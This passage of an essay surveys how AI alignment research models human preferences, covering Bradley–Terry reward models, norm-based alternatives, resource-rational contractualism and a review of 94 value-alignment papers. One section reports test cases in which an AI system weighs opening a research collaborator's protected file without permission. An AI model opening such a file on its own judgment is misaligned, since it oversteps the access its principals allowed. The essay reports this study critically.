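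Horter and colleagues acknowledge the danger of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running experiments have shown people to be less rational. Those experiments mostly show how people choose, however, and Savage and his critics agreed about that while disagreeing about whether the choices were mistakes. In practice, whoever writes the judge's instructions decides which choices count as mistakes. It would be more respectful to explain the suspected bias to raters and let them choose again, as Lichtenstein and Slovic did with their students. Raters who understood the objection and kept their answer would then keep their full weight.

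### Preferences or norms

Both repairs still assume that the aim is to satisfy people's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject that aim, along with the picture of people behind it. They attribute four assumptions to most alignment research:

- People's behaviour approximately maximises a utility function that represents their preferences.
- A rational agent maximises expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
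- An AI system is aligned with one person if it satisfies that person's preferences as far as possible.
- An AI system is aligned with many people if it satisfies their combined preferences as far as possible.

As an alternative to the first assumption, they describe a decision in three stages: evaluate, commensurate, decide. A person first judges each option separately by each relevant value, such as honesty or beauty. The person then tries to weigh these judgements against each other in a way that suits the situation, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, the person chooses based on whatever ranking there is.

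Suppose a rater compares two explanations of a homework problem, one more thorough and the other shorter. The rater can judge correctness and length separately, and usually knows how much each matters for homework. If the question is instead whether to leave a poor democracy for a rich country without political freedom, the rater may not know how to weigh wealth against freedom. The rater still has to click on one answer, and the click is used to train the reward model as evidence that this answer is better. If developers recorded the separate judgements, they could weigh them differently in different situations and notice when people have no settled way of weighing them.

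Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept single scores for narrow tasks such as shopping, trip planning or homework, where people are usually willing to trade one value against another. They point out that raters seldom report their own wishes, since developers typically ask them to judge answers against a standard, such as which is more helpful or less harmful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would make the standard the target. They argue that an AI system should follow the norms for its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those norms. They suggest that a general assistant should admit uncertainty about what its user wants, leave hard choices between incomparable options to the user, and refuse to harm others.

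This answers the Pell Grant example well. A norm that advice about college must be useful to students who can't afford it would protect the minority without anyone having to measure their utility. But developers still have to find out whether an answer meets the norm, and people disagree about that too. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read research papers with a shared list of questions. Pairs of readers agreed 89% of the time on whether a paper treated values as measurable, but only 51% on whether it treated values as fixed or changing. Norms may reduce hidden context because every rater answers the same question, but raters can still interpret it differently.

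### Approximating an agreement

Negotiating a norm for every situation would take far too long. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, combine this idea of agreement with resource rationality. Contractualism is the view that people with different values should act on terms they would all accept under fair conditions. In Levine and colleagues' version, an AI system estimates those terms with whichever method is worth its cost:

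choose the method m that maximises E[Δu₁ × Δu₂ × … × Δuₙ − cost of m]

Each Δu is how much one person gains from the arrangement the method recommends, compared with having no agreement. The methods range from applying a known rule, to simulating a negotiation, to asking the people involved.

Multiplying the gains favours arrangements that benefit everyone. If one plan gives two people gains of 9 and 1, and another gives them 4 each, the products are 9 and 16, so the second plan wins although its total is lower. If B is what happens without an agreement, answer A fails, because 40% of people would be worse off and would refuse it. Multiplication also avoids the need to compare utilities between people, since doubling one person's utilities doubles every product and leaves the order unchanged. But subtracting the cost of thinking brings this problem back, because the units of utility then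 affect how much thinking is worthwhile.

Levine and colleagues tested how different instructions affect language models' reasoning about such cases. In one type of case, an AI system must decide whether to open a research collaborator's protected file without permission when it can't contact the collaborator. Breaking the rule may benefit everyone in the hard cases, but mainly benefits the rule-breaker in the easy ones. Models told to follow rules gave short responses and did well on the easy cases but badly on the hard ones. Those told to simulate a negotiation were almost always right but wrote the most. Those told to choose a method first wrote responses of intermediate length and used negotiation mostly in the hard cases.

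This shows that language models can follow such instructions, but not that their answers are what the parties would agree to, because Levine and colleagues wrote the cases and decided the correct answers themselves. An AI system that simulates a person's consent could also be wrong about that person, and the collaborator may object to anyone opening the file, whatever the benefits.

### The case for the simple model

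Smart and colleagues extend the criticism to the whole field in a review of 94 papers on value alignment published between 2016 and 2024. They found that 87% used some form of utility maximisation, 82% let preferences stand in for values, and 79% never defined values. Of the papers that used human raters, 77% didn't state how many. Smart and colleagues argue that the field has adopted an economic picture of people as individuals with fixed, measurable aims, which experiments and anthropology contradict.

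The figures partly reflect how the team found the papers. They started from four well-known papers, including the one by Christiano and colleagues, and collected work that cited them. All four are about training on human feedback or closely related methods, so it isn't surprising that most of the later papers maximise a reward. Researchers can also use the formula without believing that people maximise utility. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, presents the Bradley–Terry model as a convenient approximation and denies that it implies values are really single numbers. The missing definitions and rater numbers are harder to excuse, because without them readers can't tell whose judgements a language model has learned.

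Developers have good practical reasons to keep the simple model. People often find comparing two answers easier and more reliable than scoring each one. Under the simple model, fitting the reward model is ordinary logistic regression on differences between scores, which developers can do with millions of comparisons. They can also test how well the fitted model predicts comparisons they held back. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these training methods, describes the formula as a useful approximation that often works well.

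A richer model of the rater can also be wrong in more ways. Adding loss aversion to Kahneman-Tversky optimisation made the results worse, and the quality of the bias-dependent β depends on the quality of its judge. In Shah and colleagues' mazes, the most flexible method predicted people's behaviour best but was nearly useless for finding their goals. A developer who doesn't know which biases raters have may therefore do better with a simple model whose faults are well understood.

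But this justifies using the reward model only to predict which answer raters will choose, not to measure how much good an answer does. The two differ in the case of the 60% and the 40%, and a better theory of choice wouldn't remove the difference, because even careful raters' comparisons don't reveal how much each group stands to gain or lose. Developers would need something else, such as ratings, information about the raters, or an agreed rule about whose losses matter most.

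Current practice has changed the source of the judgements more than the formula used to model them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* still treats the Bradley–Terry model as the standard way to build a reward model. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation is still used for some purposes, and *MR-Align* (2025) adapts it to make reasoning models more factual. But Smart and colleagues found many researchers replacing human raters with language models, which are cheaper and faster. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, a language model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and developers then train the reward model on AI feedback based on those principles. Deliberative alignment teaches a language model to reason about written policies before it answers.

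These methods state their norms openly, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend, although the developer usually writes them. Human bias is still a problem, because language models pick up many of the same biases from their training text. An AI judge that has learned to overvalue certainty could pass that bias on to another language model even if no human rater made the mistake.
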